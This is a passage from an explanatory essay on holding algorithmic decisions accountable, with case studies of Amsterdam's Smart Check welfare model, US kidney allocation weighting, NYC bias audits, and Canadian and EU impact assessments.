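Pamuk lists five things about an algorithmic decision that someone could be asked to justify. The table applies them to the A-level grades.

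| What needs justifying | Question about the A-level grades |
|---|---|
| One person's result | Why did this student get a B? |
| The rule | Why should her rank and her school's past results determine her grade? |
| The goal | Why keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years? |
| How the builders pursued the goal, and how well | How often would the method have given students the right grade in the past? |
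| The effects on society | Why did good students at large state schools lose the most, and is that acceptable? |

Counterfactuals and technical disclosure mostly deal with the individual result and the rule. The student could learn that a higher rank would have helped, which is useless if she was already at the top. Pamuk thinks officials should concentrate on the goal, the method and the social effects, because people made political choices about these. The government said it wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve the usual distribution. Once people could connect that aim to the students who lost out, they protested, and both the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

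According to Pamuk, the algorithm broke no law. The education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by race, sex or any other protected trait. Pamuk uses the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between "forensic" accountability, which checks conduct against existing norms, and "agent-centred" accountability, which lets people set their own standards for judging someone who acts on their behalf. A court taking the forensic approach could have approved the grades, but the public condemned them by a political standard, angry that the education system had again favoured private schools.

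The protests are awkward for Muralidharan and colleagues, who include activism among the activities that need public justification. The complaint that private schools did better than state schools is egalitarian, and some reasonable people aren't egalitarians. It is hard to believe that students were being authoritarian when they made this complaint to their own government. Perhaps they also had a complaint that could be publicly justified. A grade is supposed to certify a student's own work, and a grade that depends on what earlier pupils achieved arguably misleads anyone who reads it. Even a libertarian could object to that, though this objection wouldn't explain why the unfairness to state schools mattered.

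The students also had advantages that other people subject to algorithmic decisions lack. There were many of them, they got their grades at the same time, and each could compare her grade with the one she had expected. A claimant whose benefits stop usually doesn't know who else the tool has wrongly flagged. Pamuk acknowledges that her approach depends on a critical public and effective ways to sanction officials.

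Political accountability offers even less to people with no vote. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked. Pamuk would have the government say how it defined support for terrorism, whether the tool affected some nationalities more than others, and how it weighed a mistaken revocation against a missed sympathiser. Those are the right questions, but the government could answer them in a way that satisfied its voters and did nothing for the students. Pamuk treats political accountability as a supplement to the courts, and the students would need the courts. A standard like Binns's would also help them, because a justification that ignored their interests would fail it, even if it were popular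 with voters.

### A procedure for reasonable disagreement

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (2020) argues that choosing a fairness measure is mainly a political task, because different measures serve different people's interests, such as those of judges and defendants in the dispute over COMPAS. Since no tool can satisfy all these interests, Wong looks for a fair way to decide while people still disagree, and borrows a procedure from health care, where no budget can pay for every treatment patients could reasonably ask for.

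Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed this procedure, which they call accountability for reasonableness. It has four conditions:

- **Publicity:** the decision-makers publish their choice and their reasons for it.
- **Relevance:** they rely on reasons that fair-minded people, who want terms they can justify to one another, would accept as relevant.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge the decision, and the decision-makers can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
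- **Regulation:** public regulation makes sure that they meet the other conditions.

Wong strengthens the publicity condition by requiring an organisation to also explain in plain language what its algorithm does and who gains or loses from it. Wong considers the organisation's use of the algorithm illegitimate if it can't. Northpointe met part of this condition, but only after ProPublica criticised it, by publishing its measure of fairness and its reasons for choosing that measure.

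The relevance condition is the weakest, because Daniels and Sabin never say exactly who counts as fair-minded. They compare such people to footballers who accept the rules because the rules make for a good game. Gabriele Badano has proposed replacing the condition with "full acceptability", under which decision-makers should look for reasons that every reasonable person can accept. When every option creates losers, they should pick the one most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. This rules out overriding a vulnerable group's claims just because doing so would be more efficient for society.

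Under Badano's test, the agency couldn't defend the original tool merely by saying that it makes the fewest wrong flags in total. But the test's result depends on how people judge what is acceptable. If they judge by the risk they face, people in A have the strongest complaint under either option. Moving staff weakens that complaint by cutting their risk from 40% to 30%, so the agency should do it. If people instead compare each option with their present position, keeping the tool leaves nobody worse off, while moving staff doubles the risk to blameless people in B. Wong accepts that full acceptability can't settle competing claims by itself, but values it because it directs attention to the people with the most to lose.

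Wong also thinks voting can't replace exchanging reasons. Nina Grgić-Hlača and co-authors asked members of the public to vote on which facts about a person an algorithm could fairly use, then designed the algorithm to match. This let people influence the design, but nobody had to answer anyone else's objections. A discussion might have changed some of their minds. But discussions favour people who argue well, and Wong suggests making room for personal stories and other ways of speaking. A claimant who describes how she lost her flat after one missed payment may tell the agency more about the harm of a wrong flag than someone who can quote the false positive rates.

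### Groups that keep losing

Everyone loses some political decisions, and losing is easier to accept if other people lose next time. An agency could follow Daniels and Sabin's conditions carefully and still decide against the same group again and again. Even if each decision had a good reason, together they might be unfair.

Badano's test can put the whole burden on one group if an agency applies it to one decision at a time. Suppose an agency makes ten decisions about how to run its checks. Each time, one option gives every member of group A three hours of paperwork, and the other gives five hours to every member of another group, which is different each time. Group A always has the weaker complaint, so the agency chooses the first option every time. After ten decisions, each member of A has spent 30 hours on paperwork, and members of the other groups have spent none.

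The agency could instead count past burdens. A would still lose the first decision, because three hours is less than five. Losing the second would bring A's total to six hours, so the other group would bear that burden of five hours instead. The same would happen in the remaining eight decisions. Each member of A would then have spent three hours on paperwork, and each member of the nine other groups would have spent five. If the groups are the same size, the total burden would be 60% higher than if A had lost all ten decisions, but no one would have lost more than five hours.

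Reasonable people could also disagree about whether the extra paperwork is worth it, but the agency can't consider that trade-off if it treats every decision in isolation. Wong's revision and appeals condition could help if it let a group challenge a pattern of decisions as well as a single one. The group would need a record of who lost out each time, and that record would have to cover more than one organisation if lenders and employers are also wrongly turning down the same people.

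## Two open choices: Amsterdam's welfare checks and American kidneys

Public bodies seldom argue openly about who should bear a burden or go without, but two have done so in detail. Amsterdam tried to build a fair tool for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, and consulted the people it would affect. In the United States, the network that allocates donated kidneys has been debating since 2003 who should come first. Both gave reasons and invited objections, which is much of what accountability for reasonableness requires. Amsterdam abandoned its tool after a pilot. The American network replaced its kidney rules in 2014 and has since been trying to replace them again.

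### Building Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to an investigator. The investigator can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit her home, all of which can delay her money. More than half of these investigations turn up no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which is based on joint reporting by three newsrooms.

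In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the initial screening from caseworkers. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of the cases they investigated. They also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over child-care benefits, in which the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

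Smart Check scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It didn't use sex, nationality or age, and the builders tried to avoid facts like postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. If the scores had been accurate probabilities, that threshold would have suited someone who thought a wrong flag was about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case.

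They probably weren't accurate. The builders trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by one of the three newsrooms, points out that more than half of the people in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on welfare. The label was also a matter of judgement, as the city admitted, so the model could pick up any prejudice in the earlier investigations.

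### Which wrong flags to count

City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) sets out a general method for choosing a fairness measure. Builders first identify the groups a system might hurt and the harm it might do them, then use a decision tree to select a measure. For Smart Check, the city worried most about needless investigations. It therefore decided to equalise the false positive share, so that these would fall evenly on different groups.

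The city considered the false discovery rate but rejected it because, in its view, the measure mainly reflected how efficiently the model picked cases and captured too little of the effect on vulnerable groups.

The choice made a large difference to how the first model looked.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags ÷ people not worth investigating) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
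| False discovery rate (wrong flags ÷ all flags) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share (wrong flags ÷ everyone in the group) | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Three of the measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants. If the city had chosen to equalise that rate, it would have tried to correct a bias against Dutch applicants.

The reporters describe non-Dutch applicants as 30% more likely to be wrongly selected, which compares the two groups' false positive shares. An applicant who has done nothing wrong would want to know the false positive rate, which was 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants. The two comparisons differ because the groups had different base rates. Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate shows that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data were not worth investigating, compared with 40%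 of the non-Dutch applicants.

So even if the city had fully succeeded on its chosen measure, with a false positive share of 14% in both groups, a blameless Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of a wrong flag and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 35% chance. The city's measure makes sense to someone who sees needless investigations as a burden on a whole community, which may come to distrust the welfare office. It is harder to defend to a blameless applicant whose risk is higher because other people in her group made mistakes on their forms.

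### Reweighting the data

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found roughly the opposite pattern, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

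To correct the model's bias by nationality, the builders gave some past cases more weight than others during training. Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them worth investigating, and 100 with a Western nationality, 40 of them worth investigating. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a person, and each of the other 40 non-Western people as 1.25, both sets add up to 50. The weights are swapped for the Western cases. Nationality then no longer predicts who is worth investigating in the weighted data, so the model has less reason to treat facts associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of risk. This is a deliberate statistical bias introduced to meet a moral standard, a kind of bias Danks and London had described.

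It worked on the measure the city had chosen. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city hadn't checked for bias involving parents, and it didn't try to correct the bias against men.

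Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, as long as base rates differ. This is stronger than the theorem, which proves only that the gaps can't all be zero. For example, with 1,000 applicants from each group and the first model's base rates of about 47% and 60%, a more accurate model might rightly flag 300 Dutch and 380 non-Dutch applicants, and wrongly flag 60 of each. The false positive shares would be equal, and the gaps on the other three measures in the table would all be less than half their original size. Reweighting gave Smart Check no new information about anyone, so it isn't surprising that one gap grew as another shrank, and better data might have done more to narrow the gaps.

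### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and its scores affected real applicants. (Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a public list of Dutch government algorithms, dates the pilot to April through July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June through August.) The model had done better than caseworkers in internal tests, but in the pilot it led to more investigations than before and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one.

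The bias had also reversed from the first model, which had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants had a higher false positive share than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

The training data had a far higher share of people worth investigating than the ordinary applicant pool, so the threshold was probably too low and the model flagged too many people. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal is harder to explain. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier test, or the reweighting may have overcorrected.

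Chance could have contributed too. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of them and 80 of the men, a difference of about 22%. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a gap at least that large would still occur about 15% of the time. That wouldn't show the model was fair, but it suggests that a few months of applications may be too few to tell whether a model has become biased or the gap is due to chance.

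Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and some of his colleagues wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. But he acknowledged that the city couldn't definitely say the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

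### The council that wanted it stopped

Officials first presented Smart Check in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members were sceptical from the start, and two more meetings didn't persuade them. In response to their comments, the builders reduced the number of facts the model would use and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that screening everyone this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

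The 3% figure isn't decisive, because Smart Check was also meant to catch honest mistakes that could later leave people in debt. But the council objected before the city had run its first bias test. It mainly questioned whether the city should score applicants at all, while the city was consulting it about how to do so. Equal false positive shares therefore could not have resolved the objection.

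De Koning thought the council would never have supported the project, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may have been right, but that was a reason to ask the council before building anything. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. Elected councillors learned of it only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said councillors were being informed, not asked to vote.

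The critics didn't defend the caseworkers either. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always maintained that the existing process discriminated. She and other advocates thought the city should deal with problems such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

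The city's later *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, published on openresearch.amsterdam, presents the Smart Check consultation as an example of participation in which the council gave "valuable input", but omits the council's request that the city stop.

In January 2024, two months after the project ended, the city abolished the Participation Council. The explanatory note to the decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. Rules published the following year (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) set up a new council of welfare clients and their representatives, which can advise the city whether or not it asks.

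### Life-years, age and waiting time

Amsterdam could decide not to score anyone, but a kidney allocation system has to put someone first. A non-profit called UNOS has run the system that ranks American patients for each available organ since the 1980s, under a law that treats donated organs as a national resource. Its original rules for kidneys gave little weight to how long a transplant would be useful. A young donor's kidney might go to an old patient who would die long before it wore out, while a young patient might receive an old kidney and soon need another.

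Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) recounts the attempt to fix this, as described by David Robinson, a researcher who has studied the redesign. The effort began in 2003 with the idea of maximising "life years from transplant", the extra years of life a patient could expect from receiving a kidney. If a kidney would give a 30-year-old another 18 years and a 65-year-old another seven, a rule that maximised life-years would give it to the 30-year-old, even if the 65-year-old had waited much longer. A 2008 proposal along these lines would have favoured younger patients across the board.

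A later proposal tried to reduce the disadvantage for older patients. In Robinson's simplified description, the youngest fifth of kidneys would go to the youngest fifth of patients, and the rest would go to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Older patients would have received more kidneys than under the life-years plan. But federal officials argued that such explicit use of age broke the Age Discrimination Act, which applies to programmes that receive federal money.

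In the public debates, a patient also raised an objection that the designers might not have thought of. The patient had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition, and said that healthy habits had kept their diseased kidneys working for years. Under the proposal, that effort would give the patient a lower place in the queue, because they would need a transplant at an older age.

The system that took effect in late 2014 was a compromise. According to the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022), waiting time is the main factor in a patient's rank, but the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest go preferentially to the fifth of patients with the longest estimated survival after a transplant. (Stanford HAI's account of Robinson's talk gets this backwards, with waiting time deciding who gets the youngest kidneys.) The survival estimate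 still includes age, alongside factors such as diabetes, so the network kept some of the life-years idea but gave up an explicit preference for the young.

The compromise achieved at least part of its aim. *Deceased Donor Renal Allograft Utility in Adult Single and Multi-organ Transplantation* concludes that the patients with the longest expected survival now get better kidneys sooner. But few patients with diabetes qualify for that priority, and diabetes is especially common among Black and Hispanic patients, so these groups may be less likely to benefit. The argument about age continues, and *Fixing a Mismatch* (2025) calls for giving older kidneys first to older patients nearby, partly to avoid wasting years of use.

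Robinson also noticed that the public debate concentrated on what the proposals made visible. People argued at length about age and race but paid less attention to the boundaries of the areas in which organs were shared, although waiting times could be 20 times as long in one area as in another. Patients who could afford to travel could join the list in several places. The boundaries became a major issue only after Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued in 2017. She objected that a lung from just across the state line would go to someone in New Jersey, even if that person was less ill. The network then replaced the old areas with circles around each donor's hospital.

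### Turning comparisons into weights

In 2018 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets allocation policy, approved the principle of "continuous distribution". Existing rules sort patients into classes, so that a small difference can move someone from one class to another and far down the list. Continuous distribution would instead give each patient a single score. For each attribute that matters, such as medical urgency, the patient gets a rating r between 0 and 1, and the policy gives the attribute a weight w:

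score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The weights make explicit how much each consideration counts, and somebody has to choose them. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) describes how the network asked for help with that choice. Between January and March 2022, 431 people compared eight attributes two at a time, for a total of 28 pairs. The exercise described each attribute as a kind of patient. For instance, participants said whether a child or someone who had been waiting 10 to 15 years should have priority, and rated how strongly they felt from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme preference).

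An invented example with three patients shows how such answers become weights. A participant says that a medically urgent patient matters 3 times as much as a child and 9 times as much as a patient who lives near the donor hospital. She also says that the child matters 5 times as much as the nearby patient.

| Compared with | Urgent patient | Child | Nearby patient | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
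|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patient | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3.00 | 67% |
| Child | 1/3 | 1 | 5 | 1.19 | 27% |
| Nearby patient | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.28 | 6% |

Each row's geometric mean is the cube root of the product of its three numbers. Dividing each mean by their total, 4.47, gives the weights. Her answers aren't quite consistent, because 3 times 5 is 15, not 9, but the method produces weights that fit all three answers reasonably well. An urgent adult who lives far away would score 67, and a child who lives nearby but isn't urgent would score 33.

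Combining participants' answers can hide disagreement. If one person rates a child 5 times as important as a former living donor and another says the reverse, the geometric mean of their answers is 1, the same as if both had rated them equally. Larkin notes that opinions varied within every group of participants, so many comparisons came out as moderate preferences or ties.

### What the 431 participants preferred

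The overall preferences in the 28 comparisons fit a single order. Participants put medically urgent patients, who could no longer get dialysis, first, followed by patients whose biology makes a match extremely hard to find. Children and people who had donated a kidney came next, with opinion split between the two. Then came patients with an excellent longevity match, patients who had waited 10 to 15 years, and those who needed a kidney after a liver transplant. Patients who lived near the donor hospital came last.

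The participants put longevity ahead of a long wait, even though the 2014 compromise had made waiting time the main factor. But 65% of them were transplant hospital staff, while 10% were patients and their families and 1% were members of the general public. Larkin warns that the exercise was not a public opinion survey and that the overall ratings lean towards the views of hospital staff.

The analysts also calculated ratings that gave equal weight to each of six groups. That corrects the lean towards hospital staff but creates another distortion, because each member of the public then counts about 65 times as much as each hospital professional. Somebody had to decide how much each participant should count before anyone could use the participants' weights.

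More seriously, Loren Gragert objected in a comment included with OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update* that nobody had told the participants how far priority for one kind of patient would reduce the chances of others. This is Lindblom's objection to stating weights before seeing what they do. Former kidney donors show why it matters. Christie Thomas, a transplant doctor who commented on the same update, estimated that about 0.2% of more than 150,000 living donors, or around 300 people, would ever need a transplant and be well enough to join the list. Putting them all first would hardly delay anyone else. A participant who imagined one donor competing with one child would have thought the choice much harder than it is.

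The donors objected strongly. Under the existing rules they had their own priority class, and many said that hospitals had promised them this priority before they gave up a kidney. A single score would make their priority one attribute among several. One commenter read the early simulations as giving it at most 10 points out of 100, in which case any patient who gained 11 more points on other attributes would pass them. Some donors said that people would stop donating. Doctors in the north-west feared that sending kidneys over longer distances would cut their region's transplant rate, and one said the cut could be as much as a third.

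### From weights to a pause

The participants had ranked nearby patients last, but placing kidneys efficiently became the network's most pressing concern. Hospitals turn down many kidneys, and a kidney deteriorates while staff work through a long list of offers. Organisations that recover organs have increasingly skipped patients on the list to reach a hospital likely to accept. In September 2024 the network's board told its committees to address unused organs and skipped patients, and OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) is mostly about these problems.

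The participants weren't necessarily wrong. The exercise asked them whether someone deserved a kidney more for living nearby, and it is easy to answer no. But the question left out the best reason to favour nearby patients, which is that some kidneys would otherwise go to waste. Several participants gave that reason in their comments for keeping lower-quality kidneys close to the donor hospital.

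The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network, then reviewed the practice of skipping patients. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency directed the network to pause the related work on continuous distribution until it had corrected the problem. Three draft proposals, including a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys, were under review in January 2026. The work on lungs is further ahead: according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, the network approved a composite score for them in March 2023, and HRSA announced emergency changes to the score in 2026.

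The pause had drawbacks too. Emma Roberts, who was waiting for a transplant, begged the network in March 2025 to keep moving, and suggested building a remedy for skipped patients into the new system instead of repairing the old one first. Another commenter thought continuous distribution closely resembled the life-years model that the transplant community had rejected years before.

### What openness changed

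The two bodies published different things and answered to different people.

| | Smart Check | Kidney allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | City officials, with little involvement from elected councillors | A transplant network, under federal law and oversight |
| What they stated | The measure to equalise, the reason for it and the model's inputs | Draft rules in the 2000s, and the relative importance of eight attributes in 2022 |
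| Who could object | Welfare recipients, an outside adviser and, late on, the city council | Patients, donors, doctors and federal officials |
| What changed the decision | Error rates in the pilot | Age discrimination law before 2014, and unused kidneys and skipped patients after 2022 |

In both cases, people without formal power got details changed. The Participation Council got age removed from Smart Check, and Robinson credits public input with producing more agreement on a fair process for allocating kidneys. But a good argument was not enough to get a whole plan dropped. Federal officials could threaten to enforce a statute against the age-based kidney proposal, while the Participation Council could only send a letter, and Amsterdam went ahead until its own figures turned out badly.

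Amsterdam's openness made its failure public, but the tests also led the city to stop using its welfare model within months. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of an operational system at a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations of such systems exist. A city that publishes its results can therefore look worse than one that has never calculated any.

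Measuring the bias and publishing it also had different effects. The city's own analysts found the bias in both versions of the model, and could have done so in secret. Publicity probably made it harder to continue, since Groot Wassink said that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Reporters then found the effect on parents, which the city had missed. They could do this because the city gave them the model and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

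The evidence that openness improved the result is more encouraging for kidneys, but still limited. The 2014 rules took account of objections from older patients and led to better matches. But nobody can say what a closed committee would have produced, and patients kept receiving badly matched organs during the 11 years the process took. The 2022 exercise revealed useful objections but hasn't yet changed how anyone gets a kidney.

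Publicity has also been uneven in Amsterdam. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, last edited in September 2025, lists it as out of use. The entry still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and doesn't include the pilot's results.

The city has gone back to relying on its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls this "a bit like no decision", because the old process has biases of its own. By June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on those biases several times. A draft letter to the city council from 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, lists precautions such as having a second person check every decision and offering staff training on prejudice, but gives no error rates for any group. When the city last published a comparison,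 its caseworkers were wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and people applying today can't find out whether that is still the case.

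## Duties to audit, assess and publish

Amsterdam chose to measure its welfare model's errors, but some governments now make such checks compulsory. New York City, for example, requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, and Canada requires government departments to fill in a long questionnaire before they automate a decision. To make a trade-off accountable, a rule would have to make someone state which disparities they accept, give reasons, answer people who object, and face consequences if the answers are poor, and no rule yet in force does all four.

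### New York's bias audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under the law, which was still in effect in August 2026, an employer that relies heavily on software to decide whom to hire or promote must have that software independently audited every year, post a summary of the audit on its website, and tell applicants about the software (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

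The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. That equals the four-fifths threshold used as a rule of thumb in discrimination cases.

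Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it and can keep using the tool, unless another law forbids that. The employer doesn't have to explain the gap or say why it finds the gap acceptable.

The city also chose the measure for every employer. The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from each group, not how many it wrongly rejects, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score very well. Some auditors came close to testing such a tool. The law lets them use made-up "test data" when there is too little real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had given imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator.

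For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it. The auditor would report a ratio of 1, even if the employer interviews only the ten people with the highest scores and eight of them are men. The ratio of women's to men's interview rates would then be 0.02/0.08 = 0.25.

Missing data can hide a gap too. If s people from a group of n go forward, and x other applicants haven't stated their group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

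s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

In the earlier example, 50 more applicants of unknown sex could put the women's rate anywhere from 40/150 = 27% to 90/150 = 60%. If the men's rate stayed at 50%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, because it puts all those applicants in one group. When the researchers assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

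Even in the published numbers, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. In an earlier set of 13 reports, 96% of ratios were above that level. The two findings are compatible because one audit contains many ratios. If an audit reports 20, and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will. An employer could truthfully advertise the share of ratios above 0.8 and leave out the share of audits with at least one ratio below it.

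### Who has to publish an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the documents that 391 employers should have posted if the law applied to them. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that relied on it more would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets this test, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for the result, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

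Employers also have a reason not to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. A discrimination suit can cost far more, and a published impact ratio might help the plaintiffs.

The fines have been a weak threat in any case. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city waited for complaints, but three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the department in charge. The department had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to make most of the changes the comptroller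 recommended.

Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more audits, but employers still wouldn't have to give reasons for their figures. A rejected applicant can't sue under the law or use it to demand those reasons. Applicants can read the figures before applying, if they can find them, and look for a job elsewhere, but that choice is as weak as a borrower's when most lenders buy their scores from one supplier.

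### Impact assessments

An impact assessment requires an organisation to consider a system's effects before using it. Canada's federal departments must complete one for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a person, such as whether to grant a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce risk, worth up to 75. The score places the system at one of four levels, and higher levels bring more duties.

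Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it on Level III. If the department earns at least 60 of the 75 points for reducing risk, it can deduct 15% from the risk score. The score then falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves down to Level II. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision and the head of the department to give approval on Level III, but not on Level II.

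Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act will require some organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Act's high-risk list includes systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare.

| | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who completes it | Federal departments | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
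| What they write down | The system's purpose and data, its effects on rights and equality, how well it works for different groups, and whom they consulted | How they will use the system, whom it may affect, the likely harms, who will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs |
| Who reads it | Anyone, on a government website | The regulator |
| What happens next | The level determines further duties, such as outside expert review | The organisation notifies the regulator but doesn't need its approval |
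| Position in December 2026 | In force | Begins on 2 December 2027 |

Canada comes closer to an accountable choice. The department must name the senior official responsible for the programme, explain why it wants to automate, and publish the results before the system goes live. It must also tell people how they can challenge a decision, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, can penalise departments that don't comply. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* says the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

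Yet a department can do all this without taking a position on any disparity. The 2023 text requires it to test for "unintended biases", but not to publish error rates for each group or say how large a gap it will tolerate. The word "unintended" also fits badly when a trade-off is forced, because a careful department then knows about the gap and accepts it.

The scoring instructions create a further problem by telling departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that has never checked how its system performs for disabled people could get a lower risk score than one that checked and found a problem.

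Private companies don't have to complete Canada's assessment. According to Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026), the country has no general AI law because a bill to create one lapsed before the 2025 election. A privacy bill from June 2026 includes some duties for automated decisions.

The European assessment will cover some companies, but it works mostly as a report to a regulator. The *EU AI Act Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment Guide* calls it "a supervisor-facing document". That is a problem for claimants, who need to be able to read about a trade-off in order to object to it. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, also lists "greater allowances" for these assessments among the EU's July 2026 changes to the Act. A lot may depend on the template that the European Commission is preparing, which appears in a list of planned guidance published by IPEX, a platform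 for exchange between the EU's parliaments. A template with a box for each group's false positive rate would make it much harder to write only in generalities.

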